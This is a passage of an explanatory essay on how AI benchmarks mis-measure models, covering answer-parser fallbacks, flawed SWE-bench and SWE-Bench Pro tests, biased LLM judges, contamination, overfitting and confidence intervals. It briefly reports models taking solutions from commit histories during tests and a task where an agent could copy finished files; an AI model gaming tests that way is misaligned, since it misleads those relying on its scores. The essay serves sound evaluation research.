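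| Llama-3.2-11B | 37% | 74.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | Same as with abstention | Same as with the fallback |

The prompt told the models to answer with the option's letter. Pixtral failed to do so on 489 items. For example, it once replied, "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." The closest-option fallback still gave it credit for about 354 of them. The fallback tends to pick "Yes", which is usually the right answer on MMAD.

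The three models that always gave a letter got the same score under both rules, so a leaderboard of such models would not reveal the problem. But a model that always gives a letter can still be scored wrongly. A reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B always gave one, but it tended to restate the options before answering. Of MMAD's thirteen harnesses, eleven read the last letter in a response and two read the first. The same outputs scored 78.4 per cent with the last letter and 68.9 per cent with the first.

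The largest effect came from how ScienceQA's parser handles brackets. It accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B).", which is the form the models usually used. The script replaced these answers with random choices. When Hasan and Lwowski accepted both forms and marked the remaining unreadable answers wrong, Llama's score rose from 44.8 to 74.3 per cent.

These are small models, and outside MMAD and ScienceQA the fallback typically changed scores by one to five points. Changing the fallback alone did not robustly change the ranking, but a factory that wants to know how often Pixtral spots a defect needs the score itself.

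### What the models had actually answered

To find out which score was closer to the truth, Hasan and Lwowski had people label 130 MMAD responses from Pixtral and Llama, 110 that the parser couldn't read and 20 that it could. The labellers saw the question, the options and the response, but not the correct answer or any script's verdict. They recorded which option the model had chosen, if any. Two people labelled 40 of the responses independently and agreed on 38. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same instructions, agreed with the human label on 127 of the 130.

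The closest-option fallback marked 72 per cent of the 110 unreadable responses correct, although the model had chosen an option in only 23 per cent of them. Abstention erred in the other direction, giving no credit for the 17 per cent in which the model had stated the right answer in words, such as "No."

Abstention was therefore much closer to the truth on MMAD, although Hasan and Lwowski stress that no rule was reliable, and their evidence from other tests supports this. The scorer for PMC-VQA, a medical test, compares every response with the options, even when the parser has already read a clear letter. For Llama, this replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 153 of 600 items. The closest-option rule, which inflated scores on MMAD, lowered Llama's score on PMC-VQA by 19 points.

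Another rule ignores the text and takes the option letter the model assigns the highest probability to. This avoids parsing, but models can be biased towards one letter. On the medical test OmniMedVQA, Llama's most probable letter was "A" on 459 of 600 items, although "A" was correct on only 29 per cent of them. Llama scored 40.3 per cent under this rule and 56.5 per cent under the closest-option rule.

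A better parser helps more than a different fallback. The closest-option rule added 0.9 points with MathVista's extraction step, but would have added about ten spurious points without it. Hasan and Lwowski recommend that evaluators report how often they used the fallback and give the score under at least two rules. They released their stored outputs, so readers can also re-score them under a third rule.

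### When a test suite is the grader

For programming tasks, the grader is usually a suite of tests that run the model's code and check what it does. SWE-bench takes its tasks from bugs and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The project's programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so a different fix can be correct and still fail.

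OpenAI had tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these the tests required a specific implementation, in 26 they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the other seven had various faults.

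A task from the pylint project shows how a correct solution can fail. A user had reported that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The model has to make pyreverse read them. The original fix put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports at the start, but the task description doesn't mention that name. If a model solves the problem with a function called `read_hint`, or without a new function, the import fails before any test can check the diagrams.

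The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 tasks in the audit, which OpenAI chose because they were hard to pass. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so they are overrepresented in a sample of failures. Similarly, if the invoice company checked its answer key only for the six invoices that M got wrong and found three errors, it could not conclude that half of the whole key was wrong. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4 per cent, are flawed, but it provides no estimate for the other 362.

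Even 16.4 per cent was enough to matter. If no honest solution could pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent, and the best model at the time had 80.9. (Models can still pass some of these tasks by guessing what the tests require or by having memorised the original repair.)

Tests can also be too lenient, and auditing failures is a poor way to find that. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing code changes they reviewed, after an adjustment for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. Maintainers may reject working code because it is untidy, so this doesn't mean that half of the passes were wrong. The AI agents also had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would. But the result does mean that passing the tests is a much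 weaker standard than solving the problem to the maintainers' satisfaction.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In the February post, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks. The next day an outsider published an audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks and warned that the new test was much worse. In one task, users should be able to register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address, so a solution that still requires one would pass. In another task, the original programmers had accidentally made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They later corrected this, but the task uses the tests from before the correction, so a model that implements the operator correctly fails.

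OpenAI's own audit followed in July 2026, more than four months after the warning. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, giving a total of 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the public tasks). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, giving a total of 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

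Both percentages are shares of all 731 tasks, so unlike the 59.4 per cent, they describe the whole public test. They may be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which would make it harder to spot lenient tests, meaning those that check too little. The two reviews also differed most on leniency, which the engineers found in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 per cent. The outsider, who had started from a random sample, named leniency as the most common fault.

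Models can pass broken tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3 per cent, or 587 tasks. If 249 were broken, only 482 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those passes probably reflect good solutions that happened to match the tests, and others incomplete solutions that the tests let through, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

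### Audits with the help of AI

The blogger jonathanpgabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, used a similar method on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Its developers had spent an average of three hours of human review on each task. The blogger gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, model solution and tests for each task and asked it to rate how well the tests covered the requirements. It gave 15 tasks a low rating. On manual review, two of these turned out to be false alarms, and the blogger lacked the expertise to judge three others. One of the genuine faults was in a task about recovering lost changes to a website. Copies of the finished files were lying in a folder that the agent could open, so it could pass by copying them. (The blogger discloses a fellowship at Fulcrum, a company with an auditing system of its own.)

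In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) did this on a far larger scale. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7 per cent. The rate was 13.2 per cent for mathematics, where most answers are numbers, and 42.2 per cent for safety, where graders often have to judge free text. The agent also flagged the pylint task without searching the web or reading OpenAI's post.

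The 25.7 per cent is a rough figure because the auditor makes mistakes too. Wang and colleagues compared its findings with three lists of known faults. Between 41 and 58 per cent of the findings clearly matched a listed fault, and the auditor found between 63 and 83 per cent of the listed faults. Some unmatched findings were real faults that the lists had missed. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* requires the auditor to identify both the faulty task and the correct cause, which a GPT-5.4 agent did for 35 to 60 per cent of known faults. This accuracy is good enough to help a human reviewer decide where to look first, but not to correct a score automatically.

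### Language models as judges

If the company also asked M to write to a supplier about a wrong total, a person or another language model would have to grade the letter, because a script can't decide whether it is clear and polite. Evaluators call such a model a judge, and usually defend using one by showing that its grades agree with people's.

Automated graders sometimes agree closely with human ones. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour by AI systems, the judge agreed with human annotators 86.7 per cent of the time, about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. In the university exam that Habibullah and colleagues studied, the best model's marks differed from the average of two human graders by 1.64 points out of 35, while the humans differed from each other by 2.61. This comparison favours the model, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their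 errors. A fairer comparison treated the model as one of three graders, and the model still did better than a human.

Agreement also depends on which people the evaluator asks. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries rated by three experts and five online crowdworkers. The same judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. The crowdworkers agreed with one another quite well, so they were not answering at random. Their ratings mainly reflected which article a summary came from, while the experts' ratings also reflected which system had written it. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. These results don't show that the experts were right, but a report of "high agreement with humans" means little unless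 it specifies which humans.

Agreement among several judges is also not enough to show that they are right. In a small study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges were consistent with each other but not with human annotators. Repeated votes by one judge add even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that a small Qwen3 judge chose the better answer 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote and only 48.2 per cent with five, because it mostly repeated its errors.

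Yang and colleagues mainly studied what happens when an evaluator replaces the judge with a newer or larger one. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size brought a clear improvement on two of the four datasets. None of the steps between successive MiniMax releases did. Even the latest MiniMax release changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the two answers appeared in the opposite order. A company that replaces its judge between two versions of M therefore can't tell from the scores whether M's letters have improved. It would have to grade both sets of letters with the same judge, which is easy if it kept them.

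The software in their study also used a fallback, counting any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. Accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points when two judges debated before reaching a verdict, but some of that improvement may have come from replacing those automatic votes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. Nobody can re-score the debates to check, because the software didn't save the judges' responses.

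### Judges that grade their own kind

A model acting as a judge may favour its own answers, but giving them high marks doesn't prove bias, since they may be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from doctors, then each ranked all eight answers with the models' names hidden. If a model ranked its own answer third and the other seven ranked it fifth on average, its bias on that question was two places. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Revealing the names reduced the bias slightly.

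Model judges also favor answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge pairs of answers. No model judged its own answers, but each family's answers received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Controlling for human opinions of the answers did not reduce the effect. Much of it was associated with the judges' preference for text that was more predictable to them.

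The order of the answers was a bigger problem in that study. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, 55.4 per cent of the verdicts reversed. A judge choosing at random would reverse only half, so these judges were often choosing by position.

Two other studies found no clear favouritism. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores for answers from three models and found no significant preference in any family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern in its judges' failure rates, but raw failure rates can hide a bias if one family's answers are worse. Favouritism therefore seems common but not universal, and its size depends on the judges and the task. Evaluators can limit the risk by using judges from families that are not being tested, showing each pair in both orders, and storing the answers for others to judge.

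### What a failed item refutes

A mismatch between M's total for item 17 and the key shows that M misread the invoice only if the key is right, the question has a single answer, the harness sent M the whole invoice and the parser read M's reply correctly. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point in 1906 that an experiment tests a group of assumptions together, so a failed prediction doesn't show which of them is false. In the pylint task, the failures showed that an assumption about the test was false.

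A vendor could abuse re-scoring by reviewing only the failures, which can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose M scores 188, which falsifies the claim of at least 190. The vendor rechecks M's 12 failures, finds three errors in the key and announces a score of 191. But if the script also accepted two wrong totals among the 188 passes, which the vendor didn't check, the corrected score is 189 and the claim is still false. A fair review covers passes too, follows rules the vendor set before the run, and uses reviewers who don't know what M answered, just as Hasan and Lwowski's readers didn't know the correct answers.

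Re-scoring the stored outputs is enough to correct a score if only the answer key or grading script was wrong, but if the question was wrong, the evaluator has to fix it and run the system again. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, including some in the instructions, and released a corrected version. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed. According to Snorkel AI's *Open Benchmarks Grants*, no task remained unsolved after the corrections.

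Outsiders needed different files to find different faults. The script alone revealed MMAD's fallback, but outsiders needed outputs to measure its effect. An outsider needed the tests and the project's later correction to find the fault in the reversed "is not one of" task. Researchers at FutureHouse reported that about 30 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers in the test Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong, and they needed the questions and the answer key to do so. SWE-Bench Pro has both public and private tasks drawn from the history of software projects. Outsiders can't read the private tasks, so they can't say how many are broken.

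## Whether publication spoils a test

Outsiders could find most of these faults because the evaluators had published their files. But publication may ruin the items as a test of later models. It can inflate M's score through memorisation, look-up or selection, each of which leaves different evidence and needs a different remedy.

Memorisation happens when the invoices and their answers get into the training data of the next version of M. Look-up happens during the test, when M finds the answers on the web or in a folder it can open. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, some models took solutions from commit histories, the records of changes to a project's code. Selection happens when the company trains many versions of M, runs each on the 200 invoices and releases the one with the best score.

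Memorisation and look-up are forms of contamination, because both expose M to the answers. Selection can inflate a score even if no version of M is exposed to the answers.

### How selection inflates a score

Suppose the company trains 100 versions of M, and each would get 90 per cent of all such invoices right. A single version would very rarely get 190 or more of the 200, but if the versions' results vary independently, the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 56 per cent. The company would then release a model with a score of at least 95 per cent that gets 90 per cent of new invoices right. (Versions of one model tend to fail the same items, so the real effect is usually smaller.)

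Feedback can do more damage if the developer uses it to build the next version. Suppose an entrant submits 100 lists of coin tosses to a test of 200 yes/no questions with hidden answers. About half the lists will score above 50 per cent by luck. If the entrant then answers each question by majority vote among those lists, their small advantages add up. The combined list will score about 65 per cent on the test, but would still score 50 per cent on new questions.

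Adaptive overfitting occurs when a developer adapts each new attempt to earlier scores and the result fits the test better than the task. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues worked out how many items an organiser needs to keep the scores accurate. If developers choose all their versions in advance, the number of items grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions, so going from 100 versions to 10,000 roughly doubles it. If each version depends on earlier scores, the safe traditional method is to collect fresh items for every version, so the same increase takes 100 times as many items.

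*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes a way to test models repeatedly on the same hidden items, called the holdout. The organiser keeps these items, and software compares a model's score on them with its score on the developer's training items. If the two scores are close, the software confirms only that. Otherwise it returns an estimate of the true score with random noise added. Each reply reveals very little about any single hidden item, so the developer can't gradually fit the model to them. According to the paper, the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the number of hidden items, so ten times as many items allow about a hundred times as many uses.

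Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt applied a similar idea to leaderboards in 2015. Their algorithm, the Ladder, announces a new score only when a submission clearly beats the entrant's previous best. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that an organiser often needs only to identify the best model or produce a ranking, and that these results are easier to protect than an accurate score for every submission.

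Neither method can protect a public test set. Anyone who has downloaded the 200 invoices and the key can score as many versions of a system as they like in private. A sealed test avoids this only if its keeper limits or disguises the feedback.

### Two re-tests with new items

The 2019 ImageNet re-test is the best-known check for adaptive overfitting. By then, researchers had tuned image-recognition models to the same test images for most of a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on new images, but the models' rankings largely held.

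Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who ran the re-test with 10,000 new images, found that each point of improvement on the old images came with an improvement of about 1.1 points on the new ones, which suggests that the improvements were real. When the team kept only the images that human annotators had labelled most consistently, the drop in accuracy disappeared, so the new images were probably just harder.

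The ImageNet result is weak evidence about memorisation, because most of those models learned from a fixed set of images separate from the test. GSM1k, from 2024, is more relevant to language models. Researchers at Scale AI commissioned about 1,200 new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a public test that was then three years old. Some models scored lower on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points in the final version of the study. Scores fell in several model families at almost every size, but barely fell for the leading models of the time. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems word for word also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation explains part of the gap.

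Both results show that a popular public test can remain useful for years, and that exposure can affect one developer's models much more than another's. They are too old to show how much today's models have memorised.

### The memory probes

OpenAI looked for memorisation more directly in the February 2026 study that led it to abandon SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much task-specific detail each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model it was questioning.

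All three models reproduced a reference fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function in Django, a web framework, shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It returned the original fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, along with the four lines of code below it that the fix had removed. Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identifier to reproduce a fix to Django's rule for valid usernames.

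These replies are strong evidence that the models had trained on the material, but much weaker evidence that publishing the benchmark was the cause. The fixes were already public in the projects' repositories, and the lines that Claude quoted had been part of Astropy, so a model could have learned all of this even if SWE-bench had never been created. Keeping the list of tasks secret would therefore have given only limited protection. The invoice company is in a better position if it writes its own invoices, because the answers are not online until it publishes them.

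GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible because of flaws in the tests or descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The 31 tasks make up 6.2 per cent of the benchmark, so solving them from memory could have added up to 6.2 percentage points to its score. Some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses, and memory may also have helped with tasks that GPT-5.2 could have solved anyway.

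The study doesn't give the share of tasks that each model remembered. OpenAI reports evidence that models exposed to a problem are more likely to solve it, but gives no figure for this. The probes therefore show that contamination happened, but not how much it inflated the scores. The probes turned up fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete reference fix word for word.

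### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

If reuse adds five points to every model's score, the ranking is still correct even though the scores are too high. Hardt's defence of public tests relies on this possibility. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* gives the example of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images that more than 15,000 papers have used. Popular models still rank in largely the same order on it as on ImageNet.

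Hardt is less confident about language models, because developers train them on different and often undisclosed data. A weaker model can outrank a stronger one if it is better prepared for the test. Hardt believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

M's developer could prepare it for the test without a leak, by training it on a million other invoice questions and none of the company's 200. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this practice from training on the test data and do not consider it malpractice. The practice still distorts comparisons with models whose developers prepared less. Sealing the items doesn't prevent it, because the developer only needs to know that the test is about invoices.

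To fix this, Hardt proposes giving every model the same preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 open-weight models on 24 benchmarks, then trained each model on each benchmark's training items and ranked the models again. The average agreement between two benchmarks, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that two benchmarks put about 88 per cent of model pairs in the same order, up from 76 per cent.

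This is good evidence that unequal preparation disturbs rankings, but the models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks where training behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The new ranking shows which model would be best after training, so a customer who wants to use M without further training still needs the original ranking.

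Wang and Heckel (2026) found a similar effect with a different method in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They trained each model on one solved example to teach it the format, then gave it the test questions without the answers and rewarded it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Before this preparation, GSM8K and another mathematics test, MathQA, ranked the models inconsistently; afterwards, the rankings were much more alike. On another set of mathematics problems, models that developers had specially trained to reason led their base model by 27 points on average. Most of that lead vanished once all of them had the same preparation, although DeepSeek's distilled model kept an advantage. Because the method trains on the test questions themselves, Wang and Heckel repeated it with half of the questions held out and got almost the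 same accuracy on both halves.

Equal preparation might also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) models a leaderboard as a game in which developers can spend resources to raise their scores without improving their models. Under current rules the game has no stable outcome, because some developer always gains by changing its strategy. If the organiser tunes every model before testing it, the game has, under mild conditions, a single stable outcome that ranks the models by underlying quality. This is a theorem about a simplified game, and nobody can tune a commercial model this way without the provider's help.

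The newest comparison of rankings on public and held-out items is in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (November 2026), which introduces a test with both kinds of task and ranks 25 entries. The two rankings agreed at a tau of 0.87, and the scores differed by 2.7 points on average. This supports Hardt's view that a ranking can carry over to new items of the same kind. But the test was new, so developers had had little chance to train on its public tasks or tune models to them. The figures are more useful as a baseline. If the gap between public and held-out scores is much wider in a year, publication will be a likely reason.

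Rankings are less dependable when the new items differ in kind. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching and sorting, on artificial library records and on two real collections. A preregistered rule required a correlation of at least 0.6 on at least three of four versions of the task, and all four met that threshold. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), however, older open models typically moved six or seven places between tests of common sense and the practical tasks they might help predict.

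### What the saturation study measured

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They classed 29 as saturated, meaning that they no longer reliably separate the best models. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between the 56 public benchmarks and the 4 private ones, and concluded that hiding test data doesn't appear to prevent it.

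They measured saturation with an index that takes three steps to compute:

1. Take the best and the fifth-best score on the benchmark's leaderboard, and call the difference the gap.
2. Estimate how much the gap could vary by chance. The usual formula divides by the number of items, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results.
3. Divide the gap by this uncertainty to get R. The index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty and close to 0 when it is large.

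A benchmark counts as saturated when its saturation index is 0.7 or above. On MATH-500, the best score was 99.2 per cent and the fifth-best was 98.2 per cent. The estimated uncertainty was 3.4 points, so R was 0.30 and the index was 0.92.

The square root matters a great deal. With the usual formula and all 500 items, MATH-500 would have an uncertainty of 0.7 points, an R of 1.40 and an index of 0.14, which counts as low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues checked how this choice affects their results, benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3 per cent stayed in the same one of five categories. The figure of 29 out of 60 therefore depends heavily on the formula. So does part of the finding that larger tests are less saturated, because the formula assigns them less uncertainty.

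Four private benchmarks are too few to show whether secrecy helps. Suppose privacy made no difference and 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. Four benchmarks picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6 per cent of the time. So even if none of the private ones had been saturated, the best possible result for secrecy, a simple count would have just missed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Akhtar and colleagues compared the index values themselves, which is more informative than a count, but with four cases they could still easily have missed a real benefit.

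A larger sample wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the index measures saturation, and saturation is different from contamination. If five models can all read invoices perfectly, the index is close to 1 even though no developer trained on the answers. If one developer trains on the answer key and its model scores 100 per cent, while the fifth-best model scores 80 without having seen the key, the index on 200 items would be about 0.03. The contaminated test would then look like one of the least saturated. If all five developers trained on the key, the index would rise again.

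The study's results on age are also hard to interpret. It found that 42.9 per cent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. A joint analysis of all the factors, however, found that age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure narrows the gaps between models, but note that their data don't identify the cause. Models have also had more time to improve on older tests through gains in ability rather than exposure to the questions.

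### Canary strings, fresh items and retirement dates

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that an evaluator puts in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string, it has probably trained on one of the files. OpenAI recommends strict filtering for canary strings and password protection for published tests, but does not measure how well either works.

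The string does nothing if a developer chooses not to filter for it, or if someone posts the invoices on a forum without it. It also wouldn't have kept the SWE-bench fixes out of training data, since the original repositories had no reason to include it. Adding one takes almost no effort, so the invoice company should do it, but readers shouldn't treat it as proof that a model wasn't trained on the test.

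| Remedy | Memorisation | Look-up | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Helps if developers filter and copies keep the string | No effect | No effect |
| Fresh items | Prevents it if the answers are not already online | Prevents it unless the answers are in the test environment | Prevents it until developers receive scores |
| Retirement date | Limits how long it can affect results | Limits how long it can affect results | Limits the number of attempts |

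Fresh items are the best of these remedies, but developers can still prepare for the kind of task, and the test may still fail to separate the best models. LiveBench gets regular updates to limit contamination, but its saturation index was 0.99 even though top scores were only about 79 per cent. The models may share the same weaknesses, or the test may be too small to separate them.

Fixing a retirement date in advance prevents anyone from keeping a favourable test or dropping an unfavourable one, but any date is a guess. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and gave it up 18 months later, while ImageNet remained useful for most of a decade. Akhtar and colleagues instead propose that evaluators define criteria for revising, expanding or retiring a test once the leading models become statistically indistinguishable. That rule would identify a test that had become too easy, but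 it would miss a leak that put one model far ahead. A better trigger for retiring a contaminated test is a growing gap between a model's scores on the published items and on new ones of the same kind.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

Akhtar and colleagues call for causal studies that compare different patterns of exposure. The most convincing design would assign publication at random. An organiser could write 3,000 items to a single specification and randomly divide them into three groups of 1,000. The organiser would publish the first group with its answers, hide the second but let developers request scores on it as often as they liked, and seal the third completely.

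Before publishing anything, the organiser would test a range of models on all three groups to measure any difference in difficulty. A year later it would test new models without web access, so that they could not look up the answers. If the new models had improved more on the hidden group with scores than on the sealed group, selection would be the likely cause. A still larger improvement on the published group would point mainly to memorisation. Because a commercial provider receives every item its model is tested on, the organiser should use half of the sealed group at the start and the other half at the end.

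The organiser would have to commit to a prediction beforehand, for instance that publication adds at least five points within a year. The organiser should also predict how many pairs of models will change places in the ranking, because publication could affect scores and rankings differently. One test would not be enough, since developers mostly tune their models to tests that customers and journalists follow. An obscure test might show no effect because nobody had tried to do well on it.

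A laboratory could get a quicker result by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether their data include the test items. This would show how much exposure can raise a score, but not how often developers let published items into their training data.

The invoice company could run a small version itself by writing 400 invoices, publishing a random 200 and sealing the rest. If a later model got 97 per cent of the published invoices right and 94 per cent of the sealed ones, the company would have a reason to suspect contamination, but the gap would be only six invoices and, with 200 in each group, could easily be chance.

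## How much a small test can say about failure rates

With only 200 invoices, chance also limits what M's own score can show. Suppose nobody disputes the run, the grader or the secrecy of the items, and the invoices are a random draw from all invoices of this kind. M's score of 97 per cent then estimates its success rate on all of them, and a confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that score.

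### The interval around 97 per cent

The Wilson interval works well for scores close to 100 per cent. If M's true success rate is p, its score on n items varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95 per cent of scores fall within 1.96 standard deviations of p. The interval contains every p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p.

If the true rate were 95 per cent, scores on 200 items would have a standard deviation of 1.54 points, and most would fall between 92.0 and 98.0 per cent. M scored 97 per cent, which is inside this range, so the interval includes 95. If the true rate were 93 per cent, most scores would be below 96.5, so the interval excludes 93. Repeating this check for every rate gives an interval from about 93.6 to 98.6 per cent.

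The result therefore doesn't show that M gets at least 95 per cent of such invoices right. For the whole interval to lie above 95 per cent, M would have needed either 197 correct answers or the same 97 per cent score on about 460 invoices.

A simpler formula computes the standard deviation from the observed score. Here it gives a range of 94.6 to 99.4 per cent, which is too optimistic. It fails for a perfect score, because the standard deviation is then zero and a model that answered all 200 questions correctly would appear infallible.

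### These invoices or all invoices like them

Which interval to compute depends on whether the goal is to estimate what NIST calls benchmark accuracy (performance on the listed items) or generalized accuracy (performance on all similar items). For benchmark accuracy on the 200 invoices, the selection of items adds no uncertainty, because the test includes all of them. The only uncertainty comes from M's variation between runs.

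Take again the case in which M's results vary on only ten of the invoices, and it gets each of those right 60 per cent of the time. The simpler formula gives these margins of error around 97 per cent:

| Runs of the 200 invoices | Accuracy on these 200 | Accuracy on all such invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.5 points | ±2.4 points |
| 5 | ±0.7 points | ±1.9 points |
| Very many | ±0 points | ±1.8 points |

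More runs of the same invoices can't reduce the right-hand margin below 1.8 points. Only more invoices can do that.

Many evaluators divide the standard deviation of their item scores by √n without deciding whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report* explains that this calculation is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. For one run of the invoice test, it would give a benchmark interval of ±2.4 points instead of the correct ±1.5. Overstating the uncertainty is cautious, but it could hide a real difference between two models on the published list.

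Repeated runs also help an evaluator decide whether to add questions or attempts. NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks, and a group of them averaged roughly 83 per cent on two tasks in one benchmark, one with questions about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less between attempts at the same question but more between questions. To get a more precise average, an evaluator should therefore favour extra questions for the table task and extra attempts for the logic task.

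NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. It usually gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the data. An evaluator with 200 invoices and one AI model has little data to check those assumptions, so the Wilson interval is probably the better choice.

### Comparing two models on the same items

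Suppose a second model, N, gets 188 of the same 200 invoices right. M and N are both right on 185 invoices and both wrong on three. Of the other 12, M alone is right on nine and N alone on three.

The exact paired test uses only those 12. If the two models were equally good, each of the 12 would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3, in either direction, would then be 598 in 4,096, or about 0.15. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05, so the test doesn't establish that M is better.

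It doesn't establish that they are equally good either. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 0.4 points in N's favour to 6.4 points in M's. With 400 invoices and the same pattern of disagreement, the split would be 18 to 6 and the probability about 0.02.

A reader can't do this test with only the two scores, 194 and 188, because they don't show how many failures the models share. If M had been right on every invoice that N got right and on six more, the split would have been 6 to 0 and the probability 0.03. If the models had shared no failures, the split would have been 12 to 6 and the probability 0.24. The evaluator therefore has to publish the results item by item.

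Developers sometimes publish even less. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits claims about language models shrunk to make them cheaper to run. It applies a preregistered paired calculation to 16 claims but could not assess five of them. Four lacked necessary information, such as the number of items or the comparison model's score. The fifth concerned a quantity that doesn't reduce to right and wrong answers.

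### No failures in 200 trials

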